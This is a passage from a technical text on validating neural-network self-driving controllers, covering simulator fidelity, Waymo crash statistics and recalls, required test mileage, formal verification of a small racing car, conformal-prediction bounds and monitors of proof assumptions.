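| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The study reports that 62.5% of test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. These are actually percentages of runs (5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15), not test cases. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to nearly 100% for the second.

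The simulator's verdicts seemed to carry some information about the track results. If the two were unrelated and every run were independent, agreement at least this strong would occur in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. But the runs are repeats of only seven cases. Both cases that were unsafe in simulation were among the three with at least one unsafe run on the track. If each case counts once, chance alone would produce that result one time in seven.

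The sample therefore supports using simulation to choose track tests, but not a general claim that a drive that is safe in simulation has a 93% chance of being safe in reality. The team chose the cases deliberately and left out one group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

Replaying the recorded data suggested causes for the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. Because Apollo has separate modules, the team could inspect each one's output. With an end-to-end network, the same assertion would have detected the same six failures, but their causes would have been much harder to identify.

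### Checking the simulator

Individual runs differed far more than the percentages indicate. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another, five track runs gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of this variation arose because a person at the track had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To separate the simulator's errors from such accidents, Fremont's team re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings that had actually occurred. They measured the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths, counting each metre off or second late as 1. The averages ranged from about 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

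If the worst mismatch were small, engineers could apply simulator results to the road. A simulated drive with 3 metres to spare would still be safe if the real drive could differ from it by only 1 metre. In this study, the largest margin among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, less than the smallest mismatch, so the team concluded that its simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

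According to University of York guidance on testing highly automated driving, developers must validate a simulation before its results can count significantly in a safety case. The validation covers only the conditions in which they compared the simulation with real driving. A simulator that reproduces slow right turns on a dry track may still mispredict braking on a wet motorway.

For a network that drives from images, the comparison also has to include the network's output. Two sets of images can look much alike and still affect the steering very differently, as happened with fog in the steering study. A developer could check for this by driving a real road, rendering the same positions in the simulator, and comparing the network's steering commands for the two sets of images.

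The five simulations of each track run also produced different paths, even though their inputs were identical and the simulator was deterministic. The worst mismatches averaged about 1 to 4. The variation came either from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, since the two programs exchanged messages without a common clock. If a message arrives slightly late, the car reacts to an older picture of the road, and the closed loop can amplify the difference.

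Bloomfield and colleagues had similar trouble with an automated golf cart. Their virtual simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing changed from test to test, so they could not repeat a test exactly. This is a serious problem for a network that developers retrain often. When a new version fails a test that the old one passed, the cause may be the new weights or a message that arrived late.

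One remedy is to make the simulator wait at every step until the driving software has finished. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it removes the computing delays that the real car will have. The alternative is to run each case many times and report how the results vary. If a case passes 18 of 20 runs, the two failures are a warning that a single run would probably have missed.

Bloomfield's team also tested the real cart on rollers in a laboratory and found problems that the virtual tests had not revealed. After a single brake instruction, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. Its laser scanner either missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or misjudged its distance. The image network often misclassified a panel with a printed car on it as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. Real cars don't have white borders, so this last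 fault was partly due to the laboratory setup and shows that a more physical test can also give misleading results.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers build a conventional simulator by hand from equations for the car and digital models of streets and people. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recorded drives. It generates what the sensors would record next, given the recent past and the car's next action. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) and the Waymo World Model (2026) both generate camera video, and Waymo's also generates laser-scanner data.

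Learned simulators can produce more realistic images than hand-built ones, which reduces one source of error for networks that drive from cameras, but they make assertions harder to apply. A conventional simulator stores the exact position of every pedestrian, so an assertion can look up the distance. A learned simulator's video doesn't include these positions. The developer can estimate them from the video with another network, which may be wrong, or specify where the simulator should put the pedestrian and then check that the person in the video appears there.

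The simulator and the controller may also share errors. Suppose a company trains both on recordings from the same fleet, in which pedestrians almost never stop halfway across the road. The controller learns to predict that pedestrians will keep walking, and the simulator learns to generate pedestrians who do. Every assertion passes in simulation, but when a pedestrian hesitates on a real road, the controller still predicts that they will keep walking.

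As a rough illustration, suppose the controller mishandles 1% of situations and the simulator misrepresents 1% in a way that would hide the mistake. If the two sets of situations are unrelated, the simulator hides a fault in about one situation in 10,000, but if the same gap in the recordings causes both errors, the simulator could hide a fault in one in 100. Running more simulations would not show which case applies.

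Developers can reduce the overlap by training the two networks on drives from different cities and vehicles, and by holding back recordings of rare events to test the simulator. These steps help less if the missing event is rare everywhere. Hand-written scenarios help in that case because they do not depend on what the fleet recorded. Fremont's team could make a simulated pedestrian hesitate with a few lines of code, then make a dummy do the same on the track.

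## Road trials and fleet records

Developers use several kinds of physical driving, ranging from test tracks, where an engineer decides when a dummy moves, to public roads, where nobody plans who will step off the kerb. These kinds of driving differ mainly in who chooses the situations and who prevents a crash when the controller makes a mistake.

### From the test track to driverless service

On a track, engineers can arrange dangerous situations and repeat them. The results cover only situations that somebody thought of or, as in the tests by Fremont's team, found through simulation.

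In a supervised road test, the car drives in ordinary traffic and a trained driver takes over when something looks wrong, so the crash record measures the car and driver together. Suppose drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles without a crash. Some takeovers may have prevented a crash, while others interrupted a safe manoeuvre. The developer can simulate what the car would have done next, but the answer depends on the simulator. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, count a crash against the automation even if the supervisor took over at the last moment to avoid it. Supervision can also fail, as it did in 2018 when an Uber development vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian.

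A developer can also run new software in a car that a human is driving. The software receives live sensor data and calculates driving commands, but these have no effect on the car. The developer can safely test the software this way over many miles and in rare weather, and each difference between its commands and the human driver's actions is worth examining. But this open-loop test has the same weakness as a test on recorded drives, because the network's errors never move the car.

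Only driverless service tests the complete system in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel to correct it. It provides the best evidence about real crash rates, but the developer must decide that the car is safe enough to release before collecting that evidence.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To show with confidence C that the failure rate is at most p, a developer needs a clean record so long that a car with rate p would achieve it with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

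e^(−pn) ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ −ln(1 − C)/p.

For 95% confidence, the developer needs a failure-free record about three times as long as the average distance between failures at the rate p, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their result for the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

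2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. The table also applies the formula to more frequent events. The first two human rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it operates, and the third is the national rate from the RAND calculation.

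| Event | Human rate | Failure-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | Less than 2 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 69 weeks |

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if no deaths occur. With one death, the condition becomes e^(−pn)(1 + pn) ≤ 1 − C, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. With two, it is about 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

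The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but software, roads and weather change. Waymo pools the miles from all its driverless software releases because each release has too few miles on its own.

### Injuries

Waymo's newest figures run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

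The approximate counts below are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals, calculated from those counts, account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not error in the human benchmark.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
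| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers under its benchmark. It had 7 that involved pedestrians (93 expected) and 9 that involved cyclists (65 expected). The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Many of these were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind 13 times, and the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice.

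Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but it publishes the underlying data and used much the same method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). As a separate check, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

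This comparison is difficult mainly because operators of automated cars had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often report nothing. The three researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

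The two studies report similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but from very different rates. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh's team found 1.49. Waymo adjusts its benchmark upwards for unreported injuries and for the busier districts where it drives. Its own rate also includes minor injuries that Teoh's team would often have left out. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with Teoh's human rate would give a reduction of only 55%, but the two rates cover different kinds of crash.

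The agreement supports the finding because the two methods make different assumptions about reporting. But both rely on Waymo's crash reports and published mileage, so they are not fully independent. If Waymo missed or misreported serious crashes, both results would be too favourable.

Teoh and colleagues also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, because crashes that deployed airbags fell by a similar proportion, and airbags deploy in empty cars too. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the researchers stress that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

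An overall reduction in crashes can also hide a higher risk for one group. The mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists this transfer of risk among the problems with judging safety by net crash rates. In the 50 million miles that Teoh's team studied, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That figure was based on three crashes and had a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been much lower or much higher than the human rate. Waymo's larger record now points to a clear improvement, with 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

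### Deaths

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh's team found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles. In the same places and years, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, the Waymo cars would be expected to be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have a one in three chance of being involved in none.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately. It has counted three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. As a rough check, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles at the institute's rate. If only one of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well by chance about 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, the figure would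 be about 15%, which is too high to establish an improvement.

### The school buses

Cars with a low crash rate can still break a particular traffic rule repeatedly. American drivers, for example, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. One clear violation refutes the claim that a car always obeys this rule.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week.

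Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that change, it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

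Most of the 100 million miles came from earlier releases, so they were poor evidence about this fault. Waymo says it evaluates every new release before approving it, but those checks did not stop this one. More supervised driving might not have helped much. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between the broad rollout in mid-September and the end of the repair in mid-November. There were twelve citations in that time, or one per 1.5 million miles, so a million supervised miles would have had only about an even chance of including a case that led to a citation.

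Citations understate the problem of Waymo cars committing violations near stopped school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions 19 violations documented by one school district. Even so, ordinary driving is an inefficient way to find a fault that occurs only near stopped school buses. A developer could learn more by simulating a few hundred bus stops and checking that the car never moves off while the stop arm is out. The simulations would have to reproduce whatever caused the software to classify the car as blocking the bus.

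Waymo installed a repair on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, after what it called "successful validation" in its filing. A year later, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March, and that the new investigation is not a finding against the company.

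The validation may still have been correct about the fault it examined. If the later incidents had other causes, Waymo could have fixed the original error even though the broader claim, that its cars stay stopped for school buses, was still false.

### The flooded road

A second recall concerns a situation that the fleet had probably met too rarely to expose the fault. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and continued.

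The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The behaviour may therefore have been present during several years of successful driving, including most of the miles used in Waymo's crash statistics. Those miles were good evidence about common dangers such as junctions and pedestrians, but they included too few floods on faster roads to test how the software handled them.

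Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and altered maps, while it developed a final repair. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not correct the controller's response to water. The safety argument now depends partly on weather forecasts and maps to keep the cars away from floods.

### New cities, roads and companies

A fleet's safety record in one place may only partly apply in another. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo reached its first statistically significant results for Atlanta, on injury and airbag crashes, after about 5.4 million driverless miles there. By the end of June it had driven 8.6 million. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths for the city, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer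 than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The cities in Waymo's comparison have little snow, so the figures provide almost no evidence about driving in it. The comparison also excludes freeways, where problems appeared in 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways after three entered closed construction zones on separate occasions. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges the subsequent recall of up to 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so even a freeway crash rate might not have revealed the fault.

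One company's good record is also hard to apply to another. Teoh's team could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other operators did not publish enough mileage data. The team's results are not evidence that a different company's neural controller would perform as well.

### Which component earned the result

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign credit or blame within one system. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

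The car had already stopped correctly, but its software still sent the assistant a question. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the design let that one mistake set the car moving. The correct stop did not make the whole system safe, and retraining the driving network might do nothing to prevent a repeat.

The same difficulty applies to successful drives. The car's record reflects its driving network, any software that checks the network's decisions, its maps, its weather restrictions and its remote staff, as well as other drivers who brake or swerve in time. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles, and the checking software blocks 999 out of 1,000 of them. The car then follows a dangerous path once in 10 million miles. A network that proposes a dangerous path once in a million miles, with software that blocks nine out of ten, produces the same record. Crash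 statistics alone cannot show that the first network makes this error a hundred times as often as the second.

To separate the planner's contribution from the guard's, a developer has to record what the planner proposed and what the guard changed, then estimate what would have happened without the change. The estimate comes from a simulator because switching off the guard in traffic would be too dangerous. Without such data, a good record over 271 million miles supports a claim about the complete service, but it cannot show that the neural controller is safe on its own or that a proof about the network was correct.

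## Whether a proof still holds on a real car

A proof about a driving network shows that the car is safe if certain assumptions hold. The highway proof, for instance, assumes a minimum strength for the car's own brakes, a maximum for those of the car ahead, and correct measurements of both cars. Someone has to measure whether a physical car meets these assumptions. A fleet's crash record is not enough to establish this, because a car can violate an assumption many times without hitting anything.

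### The chance that an assumption fails

In every unsafe drive, either at least one assumption failed or all of them held. So

P(unsafe) ≤ P(assumptions fail) + P(unsafe while they hold).

A sound proof reduces the last term to zero and leaves the other unchanged, so the chance of an unsafe drive is at most the chance that an assumption fails. The true chance may be much lower, because a failed assumption often does no harm. For example, if the brakes are slightly weaker than the proof assumes, the car is in danger only when it needs more braking than they can provide.

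The remaining term grows with driving time. Suppose a proof assumes that a perception network misjudges the gap to the car ahead by no more than a metre, and that the network breaks this limit in one camera frame in a million. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. The chance of at least one failure in that hour cannot be more than the sum of the chances for each frame:

36,000 × 0.000001 = 3.6%.

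This sum, known as the union bound, is valid however the failures are related. If the frames failed independently, the exact figure would be 3.5%. Real failures probably come in bursts, since low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in a row. If every burst lasted 100 frames, the chance of one occurring in an hour would be only about 0.036%. A developer who knows only the average failure rate cannot tell which figure applies, and has to use 3.6%.

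That is high for a car, since Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles works out to about 0.009% per hour at 25 mph. For the union bound to be that low, the network could break its limit in at most one frame in about 380 million.

### Twelve controllers in a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports an early direct test that put verified networks into a physical car and counted the crashes. The car, a one-tenth-scale racing car called the F1/10, drove along a hallway and round a right-angled corner at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many rays. A small end-to-end neural network turned these distances directly into a steering angle.

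The team wrote equations for the car's motion and a LiDAR model that uses the car's position and heading to calculate the distance each ray should measure. They trained the controllers on these models with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and the newer TD3. In both, a network learns by trial and error, and here it received a reward for every step without a crash. The twelve networks that later drove the car had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and took 21 LiDAR rays as input.

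The team wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to get round the corner. Their tool, Verisig, used reachability analysis on one thin slice of the strip at a time. It succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers and ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on the last one. These five are "unverified" because no proof was completed; the tool did not find a fault in them.

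More rays made the proofs much harder. With 41 rays, Verisig almost finished verifying one controller, but two of the 100 slices were still running after 24 hours. It finished none with 61 rays, and a full scan has 1,081. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network. Most went to the car and its LiDAR, partly because the tool must follow separate cases whenever a ray might hit either of two walls. Slanting rays are also very sensitive to the car's heading. If a wall is 1 metre away and the car turns by one degree, the length of a ray 10 degrees from the perpendicular changes by about 3 millimetres, but that of a ray at 75 degrees changes by 27 centimetres.

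Each controller then made ten 7-second runs in each of two versions of a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. In one version, the team had covered most of the reflective surfaces. A shiny surface can deflect a LiDAR ray, so the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. The LiDAR model did not include this fault.

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
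|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, unverified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, unverified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All verified | 7 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| All unverified | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

With the reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of all runs were safe, which suggests that the LiDAR model was fairly accurate without reflections. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. But the unverified controllers did just as well, so verification did not distinguish the safer ones.

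In the unmodified hallway, the verified group was ahead by nine percentage points. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −8 to +27 points. The training method also explains the lead better than the proofs do, because five of the seven verified controllers were trained with TD3, and every TD3 controller made 9 safe runs out of 10. Among the DDPG controllers, the two verified ones made 0 and 2 safe runs out of 10, while two of the unverified ones made 8 each. That comparison rests on very few controllers, and another unverified one made no safe runs.

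These crashes are consistent with the proofs. If the proofs and the equations of motion were right, some assumption failed whenever a verified controller crashed. This happened in at least 6 of 70 seven-second runs (about 9%) with the surfaces covered and at least 23 of 70 (about 33%) with them uncovered.

How hard it was to prove a controller safe may have been more informative than whether the proof succeeded. Verisig could prove the five TD3 controllers safe in slices 0.5 centimetres wide, but needed 0.2-centimetre slices for the two DDPG controllers. The team suggests that networks needing thinner slices may be less robust to disturbed inputs, and the two DDPG controllers were the ones that coped badly with reflections. However, one controller that Verisig could not verify even in 0.1-centimetre slices made 8 safe runs.

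### Putting the reflections into the simulator

Ivanov's team then simulated four of the controllers with five rays missing at random near the corner, a pattern they had seen in a scan that led to a crash.

| Controller | Proof | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe real runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | Yes | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | No | 51% | 4 of 10 |
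| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | Yes | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | Yes | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated percentages differ from the real ones, but they separate the weak controllers from the strong ones, which the proofs had not done. The team chose the fault pattern after seeing the crashes, so the simulation explained the result but did not predict it. The team also tried and failed to train a controller that could tolerate the missing rays.

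Simulations of this kind can make the safety estimate less pessimistic. If the proof is sound, then

P(unsafe) = P(assumptions fail) × P(unsafe, given that they fail).

Engineers can drive a real car to measure how often an assumption fails, then use simulation to estimate how often that failure causes harm. If LiDAR faults occurred near the corner in 30% of runs, the simulated figures imply that the weakest controller in the table would crash in about 23% of runs (0.3 × 0.76) and the strongest in about 5% (0.3 × 0.17).

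To measure the first factor, the developer has to record whether the assumptions held on each trial drive, as well as any crashes. One way to check the assumptions is to compare the LiDAR distances with a precise map of the hallway.

| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions held | Agrees with the proof | The proof, or the program running in the car, is wrong |
| An assumption failed | The network coped with a situation outside the proof | The proof does not apply, and the failure needs a remedy |

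To corroborate the proof in Popper's sense, testers need to look for a crash in which all the proof's assumptions held, because one such crash would refute the claim that the proof holds on the car. Safe drives in which an assumption failed, even a thousand of them, would be evidence for the network's safety but not for the proof.

### A measured limit on perception error

Engineers can repair a false assumption by replacing it with a weaker one that they can measure. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat the output of a perception network as the true value plus an error, rather than modelling the sensor. They find a limit that the error rarely exceeds and prove the car safe for every error up to that limit.

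The limit comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't require the errors to follow any particular distribution. Suppose a developer records 99 drives, notes the largest perception error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. A new drive under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chance that its largest error exceeds the 95th number is at most 5%. Because the method uses the largest error of each drive, the 5% covers the whole drive. Dividing that 5% among separate limits for 50 frames would allow each frame only a 0.1% chance of failure and would usually make the limits much wider.

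The developer must supply equations for the car's motion and recorded drives that include both the network's estimates and the true values. Reachability analysis then produces sets that contain the car throughout a new drive with at least 95% probability. By the same reasoning as in the inequality, the car can leave these sets only if a perception error exceeds its limit.

Geng and colleagues tried this on a simulated version of the small racing car. A network estimated the car's position and heading relative to a planned path from 21 LiDAR rays, and a hand-written rule steered fully left or fully right. Most of the large estimation errors occurred near the corner, so the team divided the hallway into regions with separate error limits. With nine regions, the analysis took 212.5 hours and showed, at the 95% level, that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. In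 2,000 further simulated drives, the errors stayed within their limits 97.5% of the time. The team reports no physical runs, so it is unknown whether the method would work despite the reflections in the real hallway.

A 95% guarantee for five seconds is too weak for a road car. An hour contains 720 such periods, and the union bound adds up the 5% chance of failure in each. The total is far more than 100%, so the bound gives no information about the hour. To get back to 3.6% an hour, the chance of failure in each five-second period would have to be at most one in 20,000, and conformal prediction would need at least 19,999 recorded drives to give any limit. A large fleet can easily collect that many, but each drive needs true values measured by an instrument more accurate than the perception network.

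The 5% is also an average over all drives. If 4% of drives take place in fog, the network could exceed its limit on all of them without breaking the guarantee. A developer could calculate a separate limit for fog if there are enough foggy drives.

The guarantee applies only while new drives resemble the recorded ones. In another test, a neural controller drove a simulated car up a hill using camera images. The team trained the perception network on sharp images but blurred the images during the drives. The error limits still held in about 95% of test drives, because the recordings used to set them contained the same blur. If the blur had appeared only after those recordings were made, the guarantee would not have covered it. Retraining the controller can also make the guarantee stop applying, even if the weather stays the same, because the new controller may take the car to places where the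 perception network makes larger errors.

### A model of what the camera will show

An end-to-end network may not output a distance or position whose error researchers could bound. For such networks, researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the car's state. They can then calculate which images the camera could show, which actions the controller could take, and which states the car could reach next. These generators, like the learned simulators at Wayve and Waymo, are often called world models, but they are small enough for a verifier to analyze.

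In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained such a generator for three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. It produces greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. During training, they penalised it for wrong pixels and for any image that made the controller act differently than the original image did. The second penalty addresses the problem with artificial fog in the steering study, where similar-looking images affected the network very differently.

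They then ran the controller with original and generated images from the same starting states, measured how far apart the two runs drifted, and used conformal prediction to set a 95% limit on this distance. Enlarging the final reachable set by this limit gives a guarantee about the original system, which in this study was itself a simulation.

In the pole-balancing problem, the method could prove success for 85% of the small groups of starting states that really did succeed, but for only 13% with the limit needed for the guarantee. In the hill-climbing problem, the share fell only from 96% to 94%. Balancing a pole is unstable, so a tiny difference between two images soon leads to a large difference in position. Steering a car at speed could have similar effects. The team added the margin only to the set at the last step, which is enough to show that a system ends up at its goal, but a proof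 of lane-keeping would need the margin at every step. In a later version of the study, the team restricts its proofs to the system with generated images and leaves the transfer to the original system for future work.

A generator that produces only one image per state also leaves out changes in lighting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges, even if the conditions change from one frame to the next.

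Their main example is a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The team divided all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With colour images, their method reached the following results in 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor:

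| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| Proved safe | 4,677 |
| Contains a start that leads to a crash | 3,498 |
| Unresolved, nearly all not yet analysed | 1,825 |

The networks probably do not cause most of the crashes. The modelled car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. From roughly 31% of the starting states, even immediate full braking would not prevent a crash.

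The more accurate perception network was harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, the method proved 120 cells safe with a simple network that misjudged distances by 38 centimetres on average, but only 10 with a larger network that misjudged them by 17 centimetres. A developer may therefore have to accept a less accurate network to get a proof.

If conditions shift, the stated ranges at least show which lighting the proof was meant to cover, and an engineer can compare them with the operational design domain. But the generator may not accurately reproduce the camera's images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it on simulator frames, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. The same is true of their generator for a taxiing aircraft, which they trained on images from a simulator rather than a real wing camera. To use either proof in a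 safety case for a physical vehicle, a developer would have to add a limit on the difference between generated and real images, as Geng's team did, using recordings from a real camera.

### Warnings that an assumption has failed

Even an assumption backed by careful measurement will sometimes fail on the road, so it helps if the car can detect the failure. A monitor for the racing car could compare each scan with the hallway's geometry and raise a warning when several rays show open space where there should be a wall.

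*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for estimating how likely it is that a proof currently applies. An engineer lists assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and builds a monitor for each, which estimates from recent observations how likely the assumption is to hold. The engineer then calibrates each monitor on recorded data, so that when it gives 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. Finally, a formula combines the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. For two independent assumptions that must both hold, the simplest formula multiplies the estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

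A monitor's estimate of the chance that the proof's assumptions hold can also serve as a cautious estimate of safety. If the proof is sound, the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that they hold. An estimate that isn't too high for the assumptions is therefore not too high for safety. It may be too low, because the system can be safe even when the assumptions fail.

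Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, both with neural controllers. One monitor estimated whether the system was in a state that the proof covers, and the other estimated whether recent measurements fitted the model. The team in effect measured how often each monitor gave a safe case a higher score than an unsafe one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

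| | Better single monitor | Two monitors multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 70% | 78% |
| Underwater vehicle | 80% | 82% |

Multiplying the scores helped, but the combined monitor still ranked about one pair in five wrongly. It also overstated the chance of safety by up to about 18 percentage points on both systems. Squaring the combined score removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average error, because the monitor then often gave low scores in safe situations.

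Too many false alarms would make a car unusable. If a monitor checks its assumptions 10 times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it interrupts the drive about every 2.8 hours.

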